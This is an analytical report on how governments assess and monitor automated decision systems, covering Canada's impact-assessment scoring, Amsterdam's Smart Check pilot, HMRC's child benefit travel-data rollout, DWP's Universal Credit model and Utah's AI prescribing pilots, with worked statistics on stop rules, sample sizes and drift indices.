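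The written answers are more informative than the number. The department had considered drift, and trained the model only on data from 2024 onwards because the rules for international students had changed shortly before. It rated the effects of a decision as reversible because a refused applicant has 90 days to reapply or can go to the Federal Court, but the effects may not be reversible for a student who has to abandon a course in the meantime.

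A model that cannot refuse anyone can still treat people unequally. If it identifies routine applications from some groups more readily than from others, people in the other groups wait longer. Extensions took 162 days on average when the department published the assessment. The department has promised to compare error rates between groups and to compare the model's results with officers' decisions. Those checks could reveal unequal treatment, provided somebody also counts how many people in each group get the faster route.

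### Weak points in the score

A department can't rely on the total score to show how badly a mistake would hurt someone, because the score also counts things like the complexity of the system's data and design. The decision and impact areas together are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. By points alone, a system could have the worst possible effects on people and still be at Level II if its data and design were simple enough. This extreme case is unlikely, because a real benefits system would also get points for using personal information.

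Not knowing an answer can also lower the score, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. This is strict for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions. A department that doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong refusal last would score the same as one that has established that they are brief.

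Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 (87%) and receive the full deduction. Immigration News Canada's account of the study permit consultations lists legal and privacy staff, the foreign ministry and unions, but no students.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the questions and the maximum score have changed. An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance project show a raw score of 30 and Level I, while its results for another project in the same programme show a raw score of 27 but the higher Level II. The two projects most likely used different versions of the tool.

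### What each level requires

The level determines how much scrutiny a system gets before launch and who may approve it. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior accountability among the changes. In the table below, the rows on notice, final decisions and approval follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of those amendments, so the adopted wording may differ. The rows on peer review and monitoring follow current guidance.

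| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | In plain language | In plain language | Also directs them to an explanation of the system | Also directs them to an explanation of the system |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
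| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Monitoring of outcomes | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and it did not require notice at Level I. The draft added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems.

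Peer review is the main outside check on the answers in an impact assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

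Peer review is a limited check because the department chooses the reviewers, who don't necessarily rerun the model. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, for example, data scientists from the foreign ministry worked from documents that the immigration department had supplied. Such a review can find a missing test or a contradiction, but is less likely to find an error in data that the reviewers never saw. Level I systems get no peer review, so no reviewer has to check whether a department reached that level because it didn't know the answers to the assessment's questions.

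The directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. If the agency had been running a counterpart of the Dutch childcare model since 2013, that system would have been exempt on both grounds.

### What other assessments make an agency find out

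Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment if they use a system that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Some other private deployers, such as banks that score people's creditworthiness, must also carry out the assessment. The EU has postponed the date from which deployers must comply.

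Before first use, the deployer has to describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those groups may suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

Under the EU rule, the deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, of the results. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and it must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. A deployer that isn't monitoring its system may never realise that an update is due. Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule as well as after changes.

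The Act also has a gap for public administration. The legal survey *European Union* (2026) points out that the Act imposes duties on administrations that use AI but isn't a general framework for automated administrative decisions. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. So Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts by averaging people's income, might not have needed an Article 27 assessment. Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based systems.

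The Dutch human rights assessment, IAMA, concentrates on whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. A team of people from different professions discusses why the agency wants the algorithm, which data and methods it will use, and how staff will act on the output. The team then identifies each fundamental right at stake, judges how seriously the algorithm would interfere with it, and asks whether the algorithm would work and whether a less intrusive method would do. The assessment does not produce a score. A team using IAMA on the Dutch childcare model would have had to discuss before launch whether the model needed data on nationality.

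Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers an impact assessment tool that requires less work for minor uses of AI. Staff first describe the problem, the expected benefits and any non-AI alternatives, and rate the likelihood and consequences of several kinds of harm. If every risk is low, they can usually stop there. Otherwise they have to explain, among other things, what a fair outcome would be, how they will measure it, how they will monitor the system and whether they can switch it off safely. These later questions are the most relevant to monitoring, but whether staff have to answer them depends on their initial ratings.

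In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 also requires federal agencies to assess high-impact uses of AI in advance. All these assessments focus on the system and its effects, but an agency may not be ready to use even a sound system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) reports this problem in two public school projects.

### Evidence from practice

There is little evidence that assessments prevent harm. Even the number of Canadian systems that lack a required assessment is hard to establish. The government published a register of its AI systems in 2025 but compiled it partly from the assessments, so a system that lacks a required assessment may be missing from the register too.

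Published assessments also can't show how often an assessment stopped a project. Departments only have to publish the final version, just before launch. If an early assessment leads a department to abandon a project, the public may never see that assessment. The study permit assessment mentions that the project builds on a discontinued one, but this doesn't show that an assessment ended the earlier project.

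Some evidence suggests that departments return to their assessments. On the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, five of six records for immigration and passport systems have a modification date later than their release date. The study permit record, for instance, was released on 12 November 2025 and modified on 31 March 2026. The dates don't show whether anyone revised a prediction or just replaced a file.

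The problems the government has found in its own scheme include peer review, the explanations given to the public and the timing of publication (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*). Officials have since changed the rules, and the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). This suggests that the government can learn from criticism, but it doesn't show that the people affected are better off. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the predictions in many completed assessments with what happened after launch, and there seems to be no such study on any scale.

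### Do authors find only what they expect?

The main criticism of these forms is that the people who fill them in usually want the project to go ahead and can predict only the harms they can imagine. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues add, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), that institutions construct the "impacts" in an assessment as stand-ins for harm. If the people affected have no say in choosing these impacts, an agency can measure them diligently and still miss the harm.

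This criticism is right about the kind of harm seen in the Dutch childcare case. If the benefits office had completed Canada's current form in 2013, staff who accepted the office's stated aim of sparing parents large repayments would probably have listed that aim as a positive impact and rated the financial risk as modest. They might well have missed how much a flag could cost a family under the all-or-nothing rule.

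But staff would also have had to state whether the algorithm used protected characteristics. They could have answered by checking the list of indicators, without having to foresee a scandal. An honest answer would have disclosed the nationality indicator at the start, although staff might have argued that nationality was a legitimate criterion. Staff optimism is therefore less likely to distort answers to factual questions than ratings of how serious the impact will be.

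Defenders of assessments reply that an assessment that predicts harm poorly can still be a useful record. Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that assessments are meant both to make developers consider harm early and to document their choices so that others can learn from them. Canada's form names the person who completed it and the senior official responsible for the programme. In the Dutch case, such a record could have shown how the office first trained its model, and it might have contradicted the false assurance of 2017.

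This reply is convincing only if somebody outside the project reads the document and can challenge it. A form that nobody checks may even do harm, because a manager can cite it as proof that the agency considered the risks. The criticism is a good reason to involve people with different expectations. For example, someone who advises indebted parents could have told the benefits office within an hour what happens to a family that loses a receipt.

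### From a prediction to a stop rule

A prediction is useful for monitoring when the agency can test it by counting. "The system may disadvantage some groups" is too vague to disprove. At the fictional agency that flags 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims, caseworkers know that self-employed people have irregular incomes, which the model may flag as errors. The assessment could therefore predict that the model will flag self-employed claimants too often and that reviews of these flags will find errors less often than usual.

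To test this, the agency needs the selection rate and the hit rate for self-employed claimants and for everyone else. It also needs a stop rule, a threshold set in advance at which it must pause or withdraw the system. Suppose 1,000 of the monthly claims come from self-employed people and the model flags 100 of them, a selection rate of 10%, compared with 4.4% for other claimants. This gap alone doesn't prove a fault, since self-employed people may make more mistakes. The hit rate for other claimants is 20%, so if the model were equally accurate for both groups, reviews should find an error in about 20 of the 100 flagged claims.

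The number varies from month to month by chance, so the agency has to choose how far below 20 it can fall before a stop. The table compares two possible rules. A needless stop is one made when the true hit rate for the self-employed is still 20%. A real fault here means their true hit rate has halved to 10%.

| The agency stops if reviews of 100 flags find | Chance of a needless stop within a year | Chance of catching a real fault in the first month |
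|---|---|---|
| 13 errors or fewer | 44% | 88% |
| 10 errors or fewer | 7% | 58% |

The stricter rule, at 13 errors, catches the fault sooner but will often stop a system that is working properly. The rule at 10 errors rarely stops a working system, and it still has an 83% chance of catching the fault within two months. An agency that withholds payment during a review has more reason to choose the stricter rule.

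The assessment should also name the manager who must act and state what must stop. Here the agency could stop using the model's flags for self-employed claimants and check a random sample of their claims instead, while everyone's payments continue. The agency should publish the rule before launch, because a threshold is easy to change after seeing the results. The choice of threshold can decide whether a model keeps running. The British advances model, with its hit-rate ratio of 0.58 for older claimants, would have been stopped under a threshold of 0.65 but not under one of 0.5.

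## What do shadow runs, pilots and staged rollouts show that earlier tests miss?

In an impact assessment, an agency can predict that a model will flag self-employed people too often, but it needs to run the model on real cases to check. It can do this in four steps. First it tests the system on old cases whose outcome it knows. Next it does a shadow run on new cases, while staff decide as before without using the output. Then it runs a pilot, in which staff act on the output for a limited number of people. Finally it expands the system's use in stages and checks the results before each increase.

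| Step | What it can reveal for the first time | Who suffers if there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Test on old cases | Programming mistakes, and unequal flagging in the agency's own records | Nobody |
| Shadow run | Whether the system works on today's applicants | Nobody, as long as staff don't act on the output |
| Pilot | What staff do with a flag, how people respond, how long they wait for money | The people in the pilot |
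| Staged expansion | Rare faults, regional differences, whether ordinary staff can cope | Each new group of people |

When an agency tests a model on old cases, it knows the true outcome only for those that somebody investigated. If investigators concentrated on single mothers, the records contain many mistakes by single mothers and few by anyone else, and a model that repeats this pattern will pass the test. A shadow run solves this problem only if experts check a sample of the new cases, including some that the system did not flag.

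A shadow run can't show how people react to the system, because no one acts on its output. A caseworker who knows that a file is high-risk may keep searching until they find something. An applicant who gets a long questionnaire may give up. To learn about these reactions, an agency has to expose some people to the system.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through the first three steps with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. According to *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, in the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city wanted to avoid disasters like the childcare benefits scandal and build a fair algorithm. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the result in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their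 tests on its own data and gave them the totals.

The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and to find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than caseworkers. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets users see how each piece of information affects the score. It used 15 features of an application. None was gender, ethnicity or another characteristic that discrimination law protects, but the designers knew that some features could stand in for these. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

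The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had labelled the application as worth investigating in more than half of these, whereas in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

### The first bias test and the repair

The city then ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city called this a pre-pilot, but it was close to a shadow run. The table gives the results by citizenship that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model.

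| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was slightly harder on Dutch applicants by the hit rate, since investigators more often found nothing wrong with those it flagged, but it was harder on everyone else by the other three measures. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one.

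The caseworkers were biased too, but differently. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. A test on old cases alone might have led the city to think the model had simply copied its staff's biases.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

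Such side effects are hard to avoid. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another have a real problem with their papers. A model that finds all of these and wrongly flags 10 people in each group is fair by Amsterdam's measure. Yet the hit rate, the share of flags that are correct, is 80% in the first group and 67% in the second, and the false-positive rate is 17% in the first and 12.5% in the second. When real problems are more common in one group and the model makes mistakes, closing one gap will usually open another. A city has to decide which gap matters most, since a pilot's results cannot settle that.

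### The live pilot

The corrected model looked fairer than the caseworkers, so the city piloted it on real applications. The model screened all incoming applications, and employees checked its results. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the Municipality of Amsterdam gives April to July in its public register of algorithms.

The bias had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also failed at its main task, because investigations increased and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old procedure. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

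The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The model had learned from files in which more than half of the applicants seemed suspicious. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the new weights may have fit the old data too closely. Some of the reversal may also be chance.

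These explanations were difficult to separate because the model screened every application, so the city had no current results from caseworkers working alone. It could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers alone and compared the two groups over the same months. Still, the city learned from the pilot within one summer that a model with good test results didn't work, and stopped using it.

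### How many cases are enough?

A clean result may mean only that the agency has looked at too few cases. If a system makes a serious mistake in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* cases contain no serious mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Cases checked, no errors found | True error rate could still be about | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 case in 100 |
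|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Almost nil |

These figures assume that the checkers notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the possible error rate doubles.

Comparing two groups usually takes many more people. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of correct claimants in one group and 15% in another. An agency that wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, using the usual 5% significance level, can work out the number it needs in three steps:

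1. Add up the variation in the two groups: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2175.
2. Divide by the square of the gap: 0.2175 ÷ 0.05² = 87.
3. Multiply by 7.85, a constant that follows from the 80% and the 5%: 683.

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the agency needs roughly 690 correct claimants in each group. If one group makes up a tenth of the claimants, the agency needs about 6,900 in total, and even then it will miss a real gap of this size one time in five. Large gaps can be found with far fewer people, and about 60 per group are enough to tell 10% from 30%.

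By the same method, Amsterdam would have needed about 1,300 people per group to reliably detect a gap the size of the one between 13.7% and 17.7%. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men during the live pilot, confirming that the figure for women was 22% higher would take about 2,000 men and 2,000 women. A three-month pilot in one city may well include too few people for that. The city still had good reason to stop, because the model was not reducing investigations, and it didn't need to know exactly whom the model treated worst to make that decision.

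### Utah loosens its review by counting patients

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health, a private company, issues first prescriptions for acne. The state sets the terms for the software's use, although it is not a public decision system. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each prescription afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

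If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription, and a doctor would see the error only after the patient had the prescription. After 500 clean cases, the rate could still be 0.6%, or 6 in every 1,000 patients. That may be acceptable here, since the software can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, but it would be much less acceptable for drugs that can kill.

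Errors in small groups are harder to rule out. If 5% of patients have a condition that makes one of the treatments unsuitable, the first 100 patients will include about five of them. Even if all five get the correct prescription, the error rate in that group could be as high as 45%. After 500 patients there will be about 25, and if all of their prescriptions are correct, the rate could still be as high as 11%. A state that worries about a particular group should therefore set a minimum number of reviewed patients from that group, as well as a total.

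Utah had already approved a pilot by another company, Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. These stages are larger than Nolla's, but 250 patients across 192 drugs averages only 1.3 per drug. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers the safeguards meaningful, but Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the scheme a flawed way to regulate and urges caution.

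In any such scheme, review shouldn't loosen based on the number of patients alone. A regulator also needs a stop rule for each stage. For example, if two serious errors occur among the first 100 patients, the physicians' approval would still be required for the next 100.

### British child benefit: the rollout differed from the pilot

A large pilot can still mislead if the agency then introduces something different from what it tested. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. HMRC had trouble finding claimants who had moved abroad without telling it, so it arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants' names with airline data and flag people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud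 and error* (2026) describes what happened next.

HMRC knew that the travel data could be wrong, because airlines record that a passenger intended to fly, and some passengers cancel. So in the pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll tax records for signs that a flagged person was still working in Britain. This check removed 12% of the flagged claimants before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 while it asked for proof of residence, and found 61% of them ineligible.

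| | Pilot, March to December 2024 | First rollout, from August 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights in the last 12 months | Flights in the last five years | Flights plus sea and rail crossings |
| Payroll check | Before contact | Moved to the end of the enquiry | Before contact |
| Child benefit payments | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Continue for a month |
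| Size | 3,656 suspensions | 23,794 enquiries by October | 50 new enquiries a week, later 100 |

HMRC moved the payroll check because it could not get the experienced employees it had planned for. It used temporary staff instead and decided the check was too complicated for them to do first. It also sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, while other travellers received six pages. Managers made both changes at an operational level, without a formal risk assessment.

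By mid-October 2025, it was clear that many eligible families had lost their payments. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the airline data showed them leaving but not returning. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

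HMRC eventually cleared 59% of the 23,794 claimants, about 14,000. In March 2026 it put the number of wrong suspensions at about 13,700, with 500 cases still open. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants. This lower figure may leave out families whose payments HMRC restored automatically. They made up about 40% of those eligible, which would roughly account for the difference.

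The missing payroll check explains only part of the failure. At the pilot's rate of 12%, the check would have spared about 2,900 people, and probably more, because someone who seemed to leave Britain four years ago has had time to work there since. But even if we count the people the check removed in the pilot, the share of flagged claimants who were eligible rose from 46% in the pilot to 59% in the rollout. HMRC attributes this rise to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. Another plausible cause is the longer period of travel data, which nobody had tried on a small scale.

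The pilot had already produced evidence that HMRC was stopping payments to eligible people. If 61% of the 3,656 people whose payments it stopped were ineligible, about 1,400 were eligible. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a small administrative burden. It judged the pilot mainly by the money saved, an estimated £15 million, and by that standard the pilot succeeded. The pilot would have looked much less convincing if HMRC had also measured how many eligible families went without money, and for how long. Even after the rollout, HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time it took to restore a payment.

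A slower start would have limited the damage. If HMRC had opened 50 enquiries a week from August, it would have reached about 500 by mid-October, roughly 300 of them into eligible families. Once people had replied, those 500 cases would have been enough to show that the rise from 46% to 59% was not chance. But at that pace HMRC would need over nine years to open 23,794 enquiries, which would delay the savings it estimates at £60 million for the first rollout. A low cap therefore makes sense as a first stage, which is how HMRC now uses it.

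A cross-government board had approved the expansion based on the pilot, but HMRC didn't have to tell the board when it changed the procedure. Utah's rule for its acne software is stricter. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which includes the safety protocol, allows the company to change its proposal only if all parties agree in writing. Government agencies could adopt the same rule for their own systems, so that approval lapses if the agency removes a safeguard used in the pilot.

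### Universal Credit: testing that continues after launch

DWP has used a model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances since 2021-22, and it still sends caseworkers a random sample of requests as a control. It calculates that flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the sample. Amsterdam's live pilot had no such comparison. The drawback of the control sample is that DWP also checks some people whom the model did not flag.

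DWP has not always published its findings. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. In July 2025 DWP published the fuller analysis that led it to retrain the model, and again saw little cause for concern.

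Some results in the second analysis deserve more attention than DWP gave them. The model flags couples almost as often as single people (a ratio of 0.83), but caseworkers refuse flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people (a hit-rate ratio of 0.24). DWP regards this as a good outcome because both ratios are below 1, but its method doesn't consider how far apart they are. DWP accepted that its results for claimants aged 55 to 65 needed further attention, although their hit-rate ratio was less extreme.

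The analysis also includes a group that a small pilot would probably miss. The model flagged claimants aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its hit rate for them was only 0.23 times as high. These claimants make up 0.1% of the data, because people of that age can get Universal Credit only in special circumstances. DWP rightly warns that the numbers are small. A pilot of 500 people would have a 61% chance of including none of them.

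The model's benefits are modest so far. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused after the model flagged them. He argues that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud indirectly. Weighing these savings against the harm would require knowing how many legitimate claimants the model flagged, but DWP's fairness analysis gives ratios between groups rather than the hit rates themselves.

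UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP has piloted similar models for other parts of Universal Credit, including self-employment, housing and whether claimants live with a partner. When an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by group, the government gave none in its written answer from October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It stated that it uses no AI models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

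Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model on live claims to choose which ones to review. Staff make all the decisions. Both statements can be true if DWP does not count such a review as a fraud investigation. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews check whether people get the right amount and can find underpayments. A good test would therefore count underpayments as well as overpayments. It would also compare the model's choices with randomly chosen claims and record how often a review interrupts a correct payment.

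In October 2026, the National Audit Office, the country's public auditor, found that DWP tries out and refines new ideas before expanding them, but could apply good practice more consistently (*DWP's approach to innovation*).

### Is a pilot fair to the people in it?

People in a pilot bear a risk mainly for the benefit of others, and welfare applicants rarely have a choice. A patient who doesn't trust Nolla's software can see a doctor instead, but someone who applied for welfare in Amsterdam in the summer of 2023 could not avoid Smart Check, because the city used it on every application.

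Medical researchers deal with this problem by asking for consent, but consent works badly for fraud checks. Dishonest applicants would refuse, so the pilot would show little about how well the system finds fraud. Honest applicants might agree only because they fear that refusing would look suspicious. Consent works better for a system that offers people something, such as faster approval, because those who decline can use the old procedure. An agency can also do a shadow run without asking anyone to accept a new kind of decision, although it still needs a legal basis for using people's data.

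Defenders of pilots point out that people outside the pilot face risks too. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated some applicants long before Smart Check, also without their consent. If an agency really doesn't know which procedure is better, a lottery gives everyone the same chance of getting the better one and produces the most reliable comparison. This is a good argument for trying a new way of choosing whom to check, as long as the check itself stays the same. It is much weaker when the pilot adds a new burden. A family that loses its child benefit for two months is worse off than under the old procedure, even if the agency learns something from the pilot.

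An agency can make a pilot fairer without asking for consent. The most important step is to keep paying people during a check, as HMRC now does for the first month. The agency can also tell people they are part of a trial, give them a phone number for someone who can correct mistakes, and limit how many cases it opens each week. It should avoid testing a system only in its poorest districts, where people have the least savings.

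Compensation also matters, because an agency that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to keep the pilot small. HMRC's rollout included some 14,000 eligible families, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 of them, about £63 each. The Utah Department of Commerce forbids Nolla to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, so Nolla's patients keep the right to sue.

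Governments sometimes relax the rules for pilots because of their small scale. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 exempts certain pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards it otherwise requires for high-impact AI. This is reasonable for a shadow run, since an agency can't complete every test before it has any data, but it is hard to defend for a pilot that can stop somebody's income. Although a small pilot hurts fewer people, each of them loses as much as they would after a national launch, and they are exposed to the system when the agency knows least about its faults.

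## Which measurements give early warning while a system runs?

A system that did well in its pilot can go wrong a year later, after rents have risen, a form has changed or fraudsters have learned which answers avoid a check. An agency can notice this in time with early-warning indicators, which are measurements that tend to change before anyone can confirm serious harm. The most direct measurement is how often the system's flags turn out to be right, but it takes weeks or months. Until then, the agency has to rely on faster but less certain signals.

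### Why the correct answers arrive last

A benefits agency learns whether a claim was wrong only after a caseworker has asked for documents, waited for them and made a decision. Banks wait even longer. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues give the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% risk of default over the next year. The bank's model therefore predicts about five defaults, but the bank can't check that prediction until the year is over. In the meantime, it checks whether its current customers still resemble the people in the data it used to build the model.

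| Signal | Typical delay | What a change may mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes | A broken data feed, or a new kind of claimant | Whether the flags have become less accurate |
| Scores | Minutes | The model rates more people as risky | Whether those people really are riskier |
| Flags by group | A day | One group now gets more of the checks | Whether that group makes more mistakes |
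| Flags that caseworkers reject | Days or weeks | The model sends worse cases | Whether the caseworkers are right |
| Results of reviews | Weeks or months | Flags are correct less often | How many errors the unflagged claims contain |

Appeals and complaints usually come later still.

### Inputs and scores

A simple program that counts missing and implausible values can detect faulty data within minutes. For example, if the tax office started sending a benefits agency annual incomes instead of monthly ones, thousands of claimants would seem to earn twelve times what they declared, and the model would flag them. The program would detect the error before any caseworker opened a file.

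Slower changes are harder to spot, and many banks look for them with the population stability index. An analyst sorts the claims into bins, for example by risk score. For each bin, *q* is the share of claims that fell into it when the agency built the model, and *p* is the share that falls into it now. The index is the sum over all bins of (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

| Risk score | Share then (*q*) | Share now (*p*) | (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*) |
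|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Index | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2 instead. Under either rule, 0.063 calls for no action, even though the high-risk bin has grown by half. An agency with 10,000 claims a month that flagged everyone in that bin would now flag 3,000 people instead of 2,000.

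Other measures give a different result for the same claims. One that du Pisanie and colleagues review is the largest relative change in any bin, here 0.5. The user sets the limit for this measure according to how much damage an inaccurate model could do. They also propose a weighted average of the changes, which is 0.15 here, above their recommended limit of 0.1. A benefits agency should therefore track the share of people in its highest-risk bin directly, since these are the people its staff will check.

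The usual limits also ignore the number of claims. If nothing has changed and the agency has 10,000 claims in three bins, chance will push the index above 0.0006 in only about one month in twenty, so 0.063 is a real shift. In a group of 50 claims, chance will push it above 0.1 about once a year. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a standard error for the index, which lets an analyst test whether a change exceeds normal variation. But a statistically significant change can still be too small to matter, such as a rise in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% among 100,000 customers.

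Even a large shift in the inputs doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that looks up everybody's credit record. A model that counts lookups then rates those customers as riskier, though their finances haven't changed. Shifts can also cancel out in the average score, when one input raises the scores and another lowers them, so an agency has to monitor each input as well as the average.

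Monitoring inputs and scores won't detect a change in what counts as a correct claim. If parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit, the same people apply and get the same scores, but some of those the model flags are now entitled to the money. Somebody therefore has to tell the monitoring team when the law changes.

### Flags and what caseworkers do with them

An agency that always reviews the 500 claims with the highest risk scores can record the score of the 500th. If that score climbs from 0.62 to 0.71 within a few weeks, either the claims have become riskier or the model has started to overestimate risk.

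Selection rates for separate groups are more informative, provided the agency knows who belongs to which group. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, and it uses the answers only if at least 70% of claimants respond. Too few of the claimants its advances model rated high-risk had responded. Age was therefore the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could measure in its published analysis. If the model had treated an ethnic group unfairly, this analysis would not have shown it.

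Britain's public auditor reported that DWP runs a fairness analysis of the model every week, according to UKAuthority. A weekly analysis can reveal a sudden change in who the model flags long before an annual one would.

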